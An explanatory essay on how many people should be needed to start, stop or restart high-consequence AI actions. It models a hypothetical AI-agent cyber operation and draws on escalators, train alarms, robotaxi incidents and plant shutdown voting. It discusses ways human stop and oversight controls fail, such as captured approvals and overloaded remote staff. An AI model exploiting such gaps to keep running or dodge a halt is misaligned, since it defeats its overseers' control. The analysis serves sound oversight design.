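# How many people it should take to start, and to stop, a high-consequence AI action

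## Start thresholds, stop thresholds and defaults

Organisations that do dangerous things often require several people to agree before an action starts, but let fewer people, sometimes only one, stop it. Heavy industry and nuclear forces have long worked this way, and lawmakers have recently begun to write versions of the practice into AI rules. Its effects depend on a few numbers, which are easiest to see in a hypothetical example.

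Suppose a government agency wants to use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to break into a ransomware gang's servers and disable them. The work will take about three weeks. Five of the seven officials who control the operation must approve before the agents start, and any one of the seven can stop them after that.

Each of the seven is an *authority holder*, a person (or, in other systems, a body such as a court) whose approval or stop order counts. The *start threshold* is the number of authority holders who must approve an action before it begins, here five. The *stop threshold* is the number who must agree to halt an action under way, here one. If five officials approve an attack on servers that turn out to belong to a hospital, that is a *wrongful start*, an action that should never have begun, whether the cause was error or bad faith. If an official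 in the gang's pay halts a sound operation, or a nervous official halts one over a false alarm, that is a *wrongful stop*, the halt of an action that should have continued. If the agents stray into the hospital's network and nobody halts them, that is a *missed stop*.

### Six settings

The start and stop thresholds don't determine how many officials it takes to resume after a halt, whether anyone can cancel a halt, how long a halt lasts, or what the agents do when officials don't answer.

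The *restart threshold* is the number of authority holders who must approve before a halted action resumes. An *override* is a rule that lets a stated number of them cancel a stop. Both put the agents back to work, but an override cancels the stop order itself, immediately and against the stopper's will, whereas a restart is a new approval, which a designer can make conditional on somebody having found and fixed the fault. Lawmakers have neglected restarts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

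A stop can also be permanent or temporary. An *expiring stop* ends at a set time unless a larger group renews it. For example, one official might be able to freeze the agents for a day, but it might take three to keep them frozen longer.

The remaining setting is the default when an official doesn't respond. Before the start, an official who is ill, asleep or out of contact counts as a refusal, because five people have to say yes. After the start, the same silence counts as consent, because only an order stops the agents. Designers can change either rule. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company AI agents, sends sensitive actions to a human approver. Approval lets the agent continue, rejection terminates the action, and a timeout either terminates it or puts it on hold, as the organisation chooses. Under a *fail-safe default*, the system stops or stays inactive when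 orders, power or signals fail to arrive. Under a *fail-deadly default*, the system carries out its threatened action when orders or signals fail to arrive. This arrangement belongs to nuclear deterrence and is meant to guarantee retaliation even after an attack has killed the leadership.

Stopping a system helps only if it halts in a *safe state*, a condition in which it does no further harm. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international dictionary of electrical engineering, notes that the safe conditions need to be defined for each application. NIST's *fail safe*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, likewise limits the protection to specified data, property and life, and adds that the failure might still compromise security. If the agents freeze halfway through moving a hospital's records off a server that the gang had hijacked, the hospital has no usable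 records. The agents reach a safe state a few minutes later, when the move is complete, so a stop order has to take them to that point.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on authorisation, warns against assuming that people who are silent have no stake, since harm to them may be hidden or delayed. It recommends that every authorisation state when it expires. It would allow a lower threshold in an emergency if the record gives the reason, the date the relaxation ends and any later approval or remedy.

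The smallest unequal rule requires two people to start an action and one to stop it. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive command before a system executes it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which applies the control to the protection of AI models, quotes NIST's reasoning that a second person reduces the risk from insiders and that rotating the duty makes collusion less likely. NIST asks organisations to consider the risk of such a rule when public safety demands an immediate response, so a designer has to weigh the delay that a second approval would add to an emergency stop. An older wording, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* preserves, said that organisations do not require dual authorisation in those circumstances, so an emergency stop would not wait for a second approval.

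### Seven independent officials

Suppose each official has a 0.05 probability of being corrupt, meaning ready to misuse the power to start or to stop, independently of the others. A wrongful start needs at least five corrupt officials out of seven, which has a binomial probability of about six in a million. A wrongful stop needs only one, and the probability that at least one of the seven is corrupt is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 0.30. Raising the stop threshold to two reduces this to 0.044, and raising it to three reduces it to 0.004. The 0.05 figure is an assumption, and a pessimistic one for a vetted staff, but even at 0.01 a one-person stop leaves a seven per cent chance that at least one official would be ready to sabotage the operation.

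Higher stop thresholds cost something when the danger is real. If all seven are honest and each notices a real danger with probability 0.6, a needed stop happens with probability 0.998 when one person suffices, 0.981 when it takes two and 0.904 when it takes three. (If each may also be corrupt with probability 0.05, and corrupt officials keep quiet about dangers, the figures fall to 0.997, 0.972 and 0.872.)

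Raising the stop threshold from one person to two therefore removes about 26 wrongful stops per hundred sound operations and adds fewer than two missed stops per hundred dangerous ones. The better threshold depends on how often operations turn dangerous and how bad each mistake is. If one operation in ten turns dangerous, a threshold of one is better than two only when a missed stop does more than about 135 times the harm of a wrongful stop. Two is better than three when the ratio is above roughly five, so two is the best of these thresholds for ratios between about 5 and 135.

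All of this assumes that officials fail separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards against catastrophe break down, points out that checks sharing a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption may fail together, so their number alone gives little assurance. Suppose that with probability 0.01 a common cause, such as the theft of everyone's login credentials, gives an attacker control of all seven officials' approvals. The rest of the time, each official is independently corrupt with probability of about 0.04, so the overall chance for each remains 0.05. The probability of a wrongful start rises from six in a million to one in a hundred, more than 1,600 times as high. The probability of a wrongful one-person stop falls a little, because some of the corruption now affects all seven officials at once.

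Relying on a shared source of information also limits detection. Suppose all seven officials watch the same dashboard, which fails to show one danger in ten, and each official still notices a danger with probability 0.6 overall. The chance of a needed stop then cannot exceed 0.9, whatever the stop threshold.

| Stop threshold | Wrongful stop, independent corruption | Wrongful stop, with the common cause | Needed stop, independent noticing | Needed stop, with the shared dashboard |
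|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
| Two | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.981 | 0.894 |
| Three | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.904 | 0.859 |

With the shared dashboard, the advantage of a one-person stop over a three-person stop shrinks from more than nine percentage points to four. Giving one official a separate source of information may help more than adding two officials who watch the same dashboard. Engineers face the same problem when several sensors vote on whether to shut down a plant.

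### How a one-person stop turns five of seven into unanimity

Before the operation begins, any three of the seven officials can block it by refusing, because only four possible approvals remain and five are needed. One or two objectors can't block it. But if it begins over the objections of two, either of them can halt it a minute later, and so can any of the five who approved but changed their mind. If a halt is permanent and nobody can override it, a single official can end the operation. An operation that needs three weeks to achieve anything therefore needs all seven to acquiesce throughout, which makes the five-of-seven rule a unanimity rule in practice.

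More generally, suppose that *n* people hold authority, *k* of them must agree to start an action, and any *s* of them can stop it. Suppose also that stops are permanent and cannot be overridden, and that every opponent uses whatever power the rules give. The action begins only if at least *k* holders support it, and continues only if fewer than *s* oppose it, so at least *n* − *s* + 1 must go along. To run to its end, it needs the larger of these two numbers. With seven officials and a start threshold of five, seven supporters are needed if one person can stop the action, six if stopping takes two people, and five if it takes three. Three is therefore the lowest stop threshold that doesn't increase the number of supporters needed. Game theorists call someone a veto player when no coalition can win without that person. A permanent one-person stop makes all seven officials veto players, although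 the five-of-seven rule alone has none.

The change makes sabotage much easier. Before the start, saboteurs need three corrupt officials to defeat a sound operation, which has a probability of 0.004. After the start they need only one, which has a probability of 0.30, about eighty times as high. In return, a wrongful operation needs seven corrupt officials to run to its end instead of five, which lowers the probability from six in a million to less than one in a billion. That gain is too small to matter if officials fail independently. The one-person stop also gives no protection if a credential theft has captured all seven approvals, since no honest official is left to use it. It is useful against bad faith only when a faction has captured five or six officials.

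The result applies only to actions that take time. If the agents could wipe every server within a second of approval, the power to stop them would be useless and only the start threshold would matter. The result also concerns the power officials have, which they may not fully use. An official who would have declined to sign may still hesitate to halt an operation that five colleagues want and then answer for the consequences. Acquiescence is therefore easier to get than a signature, but it has to last for the whole operation. If each official has a one in a hundred chance of ordering a mistaken halt in any given week, a three-week operation has a 0.19 probability of ending early. For a year-long operation, the probability is 0.97.

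An override can restore the original rule. If five of the seven officials can cancel a stop, one or two dissenters can be outvoted, but three leave only four colleagues, too few to restart the agents. A lasting halt therefore again takes three people, and a single official can delay the operation but no longer veto it. The weakness is that the same five who wrongly started an operation can wrongly cancel the stop. An override threshold of six is a compromise. One person can then pause the operation and two can end it, while a corrupt faction needs six members to push it through.

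Expiring stops achieve a similar result without requiring anyone to overrule a colleague. Suppose one official's stop lasts one day unless three officials renew it. The three who could have blocked the start can then maintain the halt indefinitely, while one official alone can halt the operation for only a day. A shorter stop can also justify a lower stop threshold under the earlier comparison of harms. If a missed stop would be ten times as bad as losing the whole three-week operation, a permanent stop calls for a threshold of two. But a missed stop would be 210 times as bad as losing one day, which is enough to justify letting one person impose a one-day stop. The rule must bar an official from issuing a new stop each day on the same grounds; otherwise, one person could halt the operation indefinitely.

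A restart threshold of five works like an override of five, but more slowly, because it returns the question to the original vote. A restart threshold of seven in effect brings back the unanimity requirement. A low threshold, such as three, removes most of a lone saboteur's power to obstruct, but it also lets three corrupt officials resume an operation that an honest colleague stopped for good reason, and three are about 600 times as likely to be corrupt as five. It can also lead to a loop in which one official stops the operation, three restart it and the same official stops it again.

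Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, combined several of these devices in a proposal for a US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. Keeping it halted would require increasingly senior approval, and a board would make the final choice between resuming and extending the pause. The proposal gives resuming as an example of a decision that might need a supermajority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse considered the risk that someone would use concern for safety as a cover for sabotage, and the alternative of letting staff only request a pause. But a request might come too late if an AI system could improve itself beyond control within hours, or even minutes. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an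 hour would limit what a saboteur could gain. The design still depends on what happens by default if the board has too few votes to resume and cannot agree to extend the pause. Either the pause expires and training restarts, or training stays halted and a minority of the board has a veto.

Unequal thresholds can also favour continuing. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, modelled an AI agent whose supporters and objectors contribute to opposing funds in a special currency. Each side's weight is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so the same total counts for more when it comes from more people: five supporters who give 4 units each have a weight of 100, while one objector who gives 36 has a weight of 36. An idle agent may start only if support exceeds opposition by a high margin, but a running agent may continue on a lower one. The gap keeps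 the agent from repeatedly starting and stopping as opinion shifts, and a lone objector has influence without a veto. The operation still ends if supporters do nothing, because the agent runs on a computing licence that expires each period and needs a minimum of active support to be renewed. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme and leave it to a separate safety limit that no amount of support can raise, so their model offers little justification for making a high-consequence operation hard to stop.

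### The unilateralist's curse

Corruption is only part of the problem, because honest people also misjudge. When any one of them can act alone, the group ends up acting on its most extreme judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

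In their model, *N* people want to take an action only if its true value is positive. Each person estimates that value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *p* is the probability that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person gets it wrong about 16 per cent of the time. With four people able to act alone, the harmful action happens about half the time, and with seven it happens 70 per cent of the time, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of the seven estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and for a harmful action the highest estimate is the most mistaken one. Requiring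 five of the seven to agree reduces the 70 per cent to 0.16 per cent, which is the best argument for a high start threshold.

The same reasoning applies to stopping. Bostrom and colleagues describe cases in which any one member can spoil a joint undertaking, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto, as "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse, with merely the sign reversed." Suppose the ransomware operation has a true value of +1 and each of the seven officials judges it afresh once it is running. If stops are permanent and the stop threshold is one, somebody wrongly ends the operation 70 per cent of the time. A threshold of two reduces that to 31 per cent, and a threshold of three to 8 per cent. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of sabotage at a threshold of one was 30 per cent. Background checks would not reduce the 70 per cent figure, because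 all of those mistaken stops come from honest officials.

Under the model, an honest official with the power to stop should assume that the decision matters and work out what that implies. A lone stop makes a difference only if the other six have looked at the same operation and let it run, which is evidence that the operation is sound. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that when true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, each of two people able to act alone should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. By the same reasoning, an official should halt the agents only when the harm looks large. Few people can do these calculations under pressure, so they also consider simpler remedies, including sharing information beforehand and deferring to a majority vote, which came close to the best possible result in their five-person simulations.

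The advice assumes that everyone has equally good information, which is often false in emergency stops. If one official reads the agents' logs and sees them enter the hospital's network, the silence of the other six, who haven't seen this, is not evidence against it. The curse is strongest for differences of judgement, such as whether the operation is worth its diplomatic cost, and much weaker for reports of fact. A designer could therefore let one official stop the agents for a stated factual reason, for long enough to check it, but require three to stop them for policy reasons.

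Bostrom and colleagues raise a broader objection to their own argument in the 2016 paper. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied the majority around them, and whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among their colleagues. A later reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends this view outright. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that where other pressures already hold people back, the curse may bring the amount of independent action closer to the right level. The second point matters for stop powers because the 70 per cent figure assumes that officials halt the operation whenever they privately judge it harmful. Officials who fear blame, or who assume that a colleague will act,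 stop less readily, so a stop threshold of one may produce too few stops among them.

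## Stops open to anyone: escalators, trains and driverless taxis

The seven officials in the ransomware example are appointed to hold the power to stop, but anyone standing near a factory machine or an escalator can stop it. It still takes only one person, but there is no fixed limit on how many people can do it. More people can therefore stop the machine wrongly, and each has more reason to leave a needed stop to somebody else.

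### The emergency-stop standards

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2015 edition, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override the machine's other functions without impairing other protective measures. In ISO (1996), its purpose covered damage to the machine and to work in progress as well as danger to people, so a worker can press the button to save a batch of parts.

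Restarting takes more steps than stopping. The stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the machine must then stay still until it gets a separate start command. The 2006 edition, since withdrawn, allowed a reset only at the place where the stop began, according to iTeh Standards. One person can do all of this, so restarting can also take just one person. But under the 2006 rule that person had to go to the button, where they would probably meet whoever pressed it or see why it was pressed.

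A stop open to everyone doesn't give everyone a lasting veto, because restarting is easy. If a bored factory worker hits the red button, a supervisor can look around, find nothing wrong and restart the machine within a few minutes.

A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, according to Eaton, a manufacturer of electrical switches. Category 0 cuts the power immediately and lets the machine run down uncontrolled. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it. Category 2 brakes the machine and leaves the power on. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 accepted only the first two as emergency stops and left the choice between them to a risk assessment. The current edition of ISO 13850 excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Giving everyone a stop button makes sense only where halting is safe, and some chemical plants can't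 be halted safely.

### Escalators

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. About a dozen people walked past him, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez writes in *The Law of Stop* that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none of them used the stop button, although it was marked and within reach. The escalator ran until a member of staff switched it off at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

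If each of the dozen riders who could press the stop button had independently had a 0.6 chance of doing so, the figure used earlier for an official noticing a danger, the chance that nobody would press it would have been about one in 60,000. Even at 0.06 each, a stop would have been slightly more likely than not. So either each rider was very unlikely to press the button, or something they had in common kept them all from pressing it.

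A plausible common cause is that bystanders don't know about the button. Two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, which suggests that they wanted to help but didn't think of stopping the escalator. Perez also cites Philpot and colleagues, who found in CCTV footage that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. A fight may be easier to recognise than an accident, but the finding makes general indifference a weaker explanation. Adding more people who don't know that they're allowed to stop an escalator doesn't make a rescue more likely.

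Later accidents in the area were less serious. The MBTA, Boston's transit authority, began a campaign reminding riders to press the buttons. In June, passers-by stopped another escalator that had caught a person's loose clothing, and the person escaped unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On 31 July, the escalator that had trapped McCluskey caught a woman's clothes. The rider ahead of her pressed the button, WHDH (2026) reported, and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman went to hospital, as Axios (2026) noted, with an injured hand. The campaign may have helped, and so may the news coverage of McCluskey's death, but two rescues are too few to separate the effects.

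Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalators' stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The original fear was reasonable. If 10,000 people a day use an escalator and one in 100,000 presses the button as a prank, the escalator will stop without good reason about every ten days, and each sudden halt could injure several people.

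Hiding the button, however, hinders rescuers more than pranksters, because a prankster has time to look for it, while a rescuer who has never noticed it may have only seconds. A gentler halt would reduce the harm from pranks without hiding the button, but an emergency stop has to be abrupt. The "glide stop" that Washington's escalators already had for routine halts brought the steps to rest within 60 inches, and another 60 inches of movement could kill somebody whose scarf is caught in the machinery.

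Penalties can also discourage misuse. Under London's transport byelaws, anyone who stops an escalator except in an emergency can be fined. A fine deters only people who expect to be identified, and Perez points out that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), a Maryland court declined to presume that an escalator's operator was at fault. A rider hurt by a needless stop may therefore have nobody to hold responsible.

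### Train alarms

Stopping a train can endanger the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez consulted in London, the rear guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. On the way he laid detonators, small charges that exploded under a train's wheels. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously. He also had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal, so the default was to stop if communication broke down. The railway required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry detonators on duty, so any of them could halt a train.

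An 1868 law required railways to give passengers only a way to communicate with the crew, not a way to stop the train. By 1933 the alarm handle carried an instruction to pull it to stop the train and a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Current British carriages combine the two approaches. If a passenger pulls the alarm while the train is standing at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the alarm alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform.

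This is because passengers can leave safely at a platform, whereas a train that halts in a tunnel with a carriage on fire may trap them with the smoke, and anyone who climbs out faces the danger of the track. The passenger may be the only person who can see the smoke, but the driver knows how far away the next platform is. The rule therefore lets the passenger report the danger and the driver choose the safe state. Between stations, the stop threshold is still one, because the driver needs nobody's agreement, but passengers no longer have the authority to stop the train.

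Passengers who can only request a stop need to know that somebody has received the request. In August 2013 an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the passengers grew more afraid because they saw no obvious reaction to the alarm and no staff.

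Much the same happened at Clapham Common in May 2023, when a train stopped with two of its six cars still in the tunnel. Around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. The investigators listed the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park as a possible underlying factor. At both stations the alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers this and the doors stayed shut. Passengers who believed the train was on fire didn't think it was safe to stay inside, so they got out in a more dangerous way.

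Penalties have not ended the misuse of train alarms. Greater Anglia, which runs trains in the east of England, recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, about four a week. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or roughly nineteen minutes each. Letting the driver keep the train moving between stations also limits these delays, because a prankster can't stop the train there unless the driver chooses to stop. An alarm at a platform still holds the train until staff have dealt with it, but passengers can get off in the meantime.

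### Driverless taxis and the missing restart step

A driverless taxi stops when its software can't find a safe way to continue. Many then send a request for help to a remote employee. The industry calls this a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk need not be minimal.

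This default gives outsiders a stop power that nobody deliberately granted them. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised Cruise and Waymo taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A car that halts for a strange object effectively has a stop threshold of one, and anyone in the city can stop it. The cars also stopped on their own, and city officials documented dozens of unexpected stops in the months before August 2023, when the state approved Waymo's commercial service, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Emergency responders warned that the stalled cars could delay police and fire crews.

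On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began moving again to pull over, and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. If it had stayed where it first stopped, the stop would have come too late to prevent the collision but would have ended in a safe state.

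Cruise says the car moved because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over, when it should have made an emergency stop. An error in the car's map contributed, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move over. The car stopped, nearly nine seconds after the impact, only because the trapped woman's body made a wheel slip and the software registered the slip as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

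The taxi had a restart threshold of zero, in the terms used for the seven officials, because nobody had to approve its second movement. Nobody had looked under the car either. A factory machine that restarted itself after an emergency stop would violate ISO 13850. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed a remote employee's permission before moving again. This would probably have caused little delay, since remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. But by then the car was already pulling over. When firefighters and police arrived, they asked the same staff to keep it where it was.

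Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier strandings may have influenced Cruise's decision to design a car that leaves the scene of a collision so quickly, since the company had a reason to avoid blocking streets. This is conjecture, and Cruise's account gives only the technical causes. If Koopman is right, public anger about wrongful stops contributed to a wrongful restart.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to tell regulators about the dragging. Cruise then paused its driving operations nationwide, changed the software and filed a recall covering 950 vehicles. Koopman recommends that after any collision it detects, a car should wait briefly for remote help before moving, regardless of pressure to keep traffic flowing.

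### The San Francisco blackout

Waiting for remote help works only if somebody is free to give it. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that crossing is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

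Waymo's data for the state regulator showed 1,593 stoppages during the December power outage in San Francisco, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Each lasted at least two minutes, city officials said at a hearing in March 2026. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, described video shown at the hearing, in which fire engines and buses were stuck behind the cars.

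Such a system can fail quickly when requests exceed what the staff can handle. Suppose twenty remote employees each take thirty seconds to answer a request, so together they handle forty a minute. At thirty requests a minute, most cars wait only seconds. At sixty, the queue grows by twenty a minute, and after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front. The numbers are invented, but the cause is the same one that undermined the seven officials' independence: staffing is planned for cars that run into difficulty separately, and a blackout puts them all in difficulty at once. Koopman made a similar point to reporters: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

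Stanford CIS, a law and technology research centre, observed that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

Whether a stopped taxi was safe depended on where it stood and what needed to get past. It could have stayed at the kerb all night, but in the middle of a junction it obstructed every ambulance behind it. A stalled car had to make the same kind of manoeuvre to reach the kerb that injured the pedestrian in 2023. Pulling over helps when the road is clear but is dangerous when a person may be under the car, so no single default can be right in both cases.

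A passer-by with a traffic cone could stop a taxi in seconds, but the first responders who could best judge whether a car should move had little power to move it. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, first responders said they struggled to move the stalled vehicles, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching a Waymo representative. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for its hotline's slow answers, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

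Letting firefighters restart the cars would shorten the delay but give them another job during an emergency. At the hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that operators already relied too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles. The city's representatives insisted that removing them was not the city's responsibility. A workable arrangement might let firefighters move a car that is blocking a fire engine but still require the company to collect it.

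People on the street could not withdraw the whole fleet either. The state regulates driverless taxis, and Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who co-led the hearing, complained that the city cannot. Mayor Daniel Lurie had to telephone Waymo to ask it to remove its cars, and the company may have acted because of his call, according to Lightsource. Waymo told its taxis to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This staged, fleet-wide stop worked better than having hundreds of cars each stop wherever their software could find no way to continue.

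Waymo afterwards updated its software so that its cars would cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported. It also promised to improve its emergency protocols and update its training for first responders. The software change reduces requests for help, the immediate cause of the backlog, but it also removes some human checks, and a car that crosses more readily will sometimes cross when it should have waited.

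That exchange is reasonable at a dark junction, where the rule for human drivers is well known and cars had already crossed thousands of times in one day. It would be a bad one after a collision, when the software may have lost track of the person the car hit. A disaster that also cuts the cars off from their remote staff is a harder case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the blackout had disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warned of hundreds of frozen taxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car that can't reach anybody needs to be able to get off the road by itself, unless it has just hit something.

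## Automatic shutdown in process plants

A refinery, like a driverless taxi, must be able to stop safely when nobody responds in time. The danger is on a larger scale at a refinery, where a badly managed stop can burn or poison people outside the site. Engineers therefore use instruments to trigger shutdowns automatically, and they plan in advance the order in which a unit's parts shut down. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) cite these systems in *AI Kill Switches* as a working example of the emergency shutdown that lawmakers now want for AI.

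### From sensor to valve

In a *safety instrumented system*, sensors measure a condition such as pressure, a controller compares their readings with a limit, and valves move the unit to a safe state if enough readings exceed the limit. The controller is separate from the controls that run the plant, so it can still act when those fail. It doesn't need a person's approval. E&E News, which investigated an attack on one such system, compared the system to a household circuit breaker.

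Suppose a furnace heats crude oil, and an electric current holds its fuel valve open against a spring. When the sensors detect too much pressure, the controller cuts the current and the spring shuts the valve. A broken wire, a failed controller or a power cut also stops the current and shuts the valve. Perez notes that this fail-safe default is the dominant practice in the industry, although the international standard for these systems doesn't require it. Its drawback is that a loose wire can shut down a furnace that is working normally.

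The automatic shutdown is one of several layers of protection. Before it acts, an alarm gives an operator a chance to correct the problem. If the shutdown fails, relief valves can release pressure, and physical barriers can contain a spill.

The alarm layer depends on somebody interpreting the alarm correctly. In November 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Operators blamed a familiar condensate problem in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. An automatic trip avoids such misreadings, but only for dangers that somebody foresaw and fitted a sensor for. Perez also cites a Glasgow factory where gas from a corroded underground pipe leaked into the basement and exploded in 2004. The factory had no gas detector, so no alarm sounded beforehand.

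### Why the order of shutdown matters

Many chemical reactions give off heat, and pumps circulate cooling water to remove it. If someone cuts the power to the whole unit, the pumps stop but the reaction continues. The temperature rises, the reaction speeds up, and the pressure may burst the vessel or force its contents out. An abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. It is safer to stop the supply of fresh chemicals first, keep the cooling water running while the reaction dies down, then lower the pressure, and turn off the pumps last.

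Designers can make part of a shutdown fail-safe by choosing what each valve does when it loses power. Springs can shut the fuel valve and open the cooling-water valve. But springs only move the valves, and pumps need electricity, so some of the equipment that makes a plant safe in a power failure needs a backup supply. A 2024 rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires backup power for systems that monitor hazardous processes by May 2027. The agency has since proposed dropping the requirement, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

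A plant that has reached a safe state can also become unsafe again. In 2002 a distillation column at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after the company had shut it down, injuring three workers. Workers believed they had isolated the column, but 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical remained inside, and steam leaking through closed valves slowly heated the chemical until it decomposed. The CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, recommends that operators keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby.

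Under US law, even a court that halts work because of imminent danger must let the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown stay to carry it out. Perez sees a similar need for orderly shutdown with AI agents, because a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. A clean stop has to cancel those too.

### How many sensors should agree

One faulty sensor can miss a danger or shut down a plant that is running safely, so engineers install several and combine their signals with a voting rule. The rule sets the stop threshold, which is the number of sensors that must detect a danger before the plant shuts down. Under a one-of-two rule, either of two sensors can shut down the plant; under two-of-two, both must detect the danger; under two-of-three, any two of the three are enough.

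Suppose each sensor misses a real danger with probability 0.01 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.02, independently of the others. A one-of-two system misses a danger only if both sensors do, with probability 0.01², or 0.0001. It trips falsely if either sensor gives a false alarm, with probability 1 − 0.98², or 0.0396. A two-of-two system misses a danger if either sensor does (0.0199) and trips falsely only if both give a false alarm (0.0004).

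Two-of-three misses a danger when at least two of its three sensors do. Three different pairs could fail, so the probability is about 3 × 0.0001, or 0.0003. By the same reasoning, the probability of a false trip is about 3 × 0.0004, or 0.0012. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* gives the rule of thumb that two-of-three behaves like three one-of-two systems for safety and three two-of-two systems for false trips. It is therefore slightly worse than one-of-two at catching dangers and slightly worse than two-of-two at avoiding false trips, as PTQ (2024), a refining magazine, points out. But it has far fewer false trips than one-of-two and misses far fewer dangers than two-of-two, which explains why it is so common.

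The last column of this table adds a 0.001 probability that a shared fault, such as a technician miscalibrating every sensor, makes all the sensors miss a danger at once. Each sensor's overall chance of missing a danger remains 0.01.

| Voting rule | Missed danger | False trip | Missed danger, with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| One-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0396 | 0.0011 |
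| Two-of-two | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.0189 |
| Two-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

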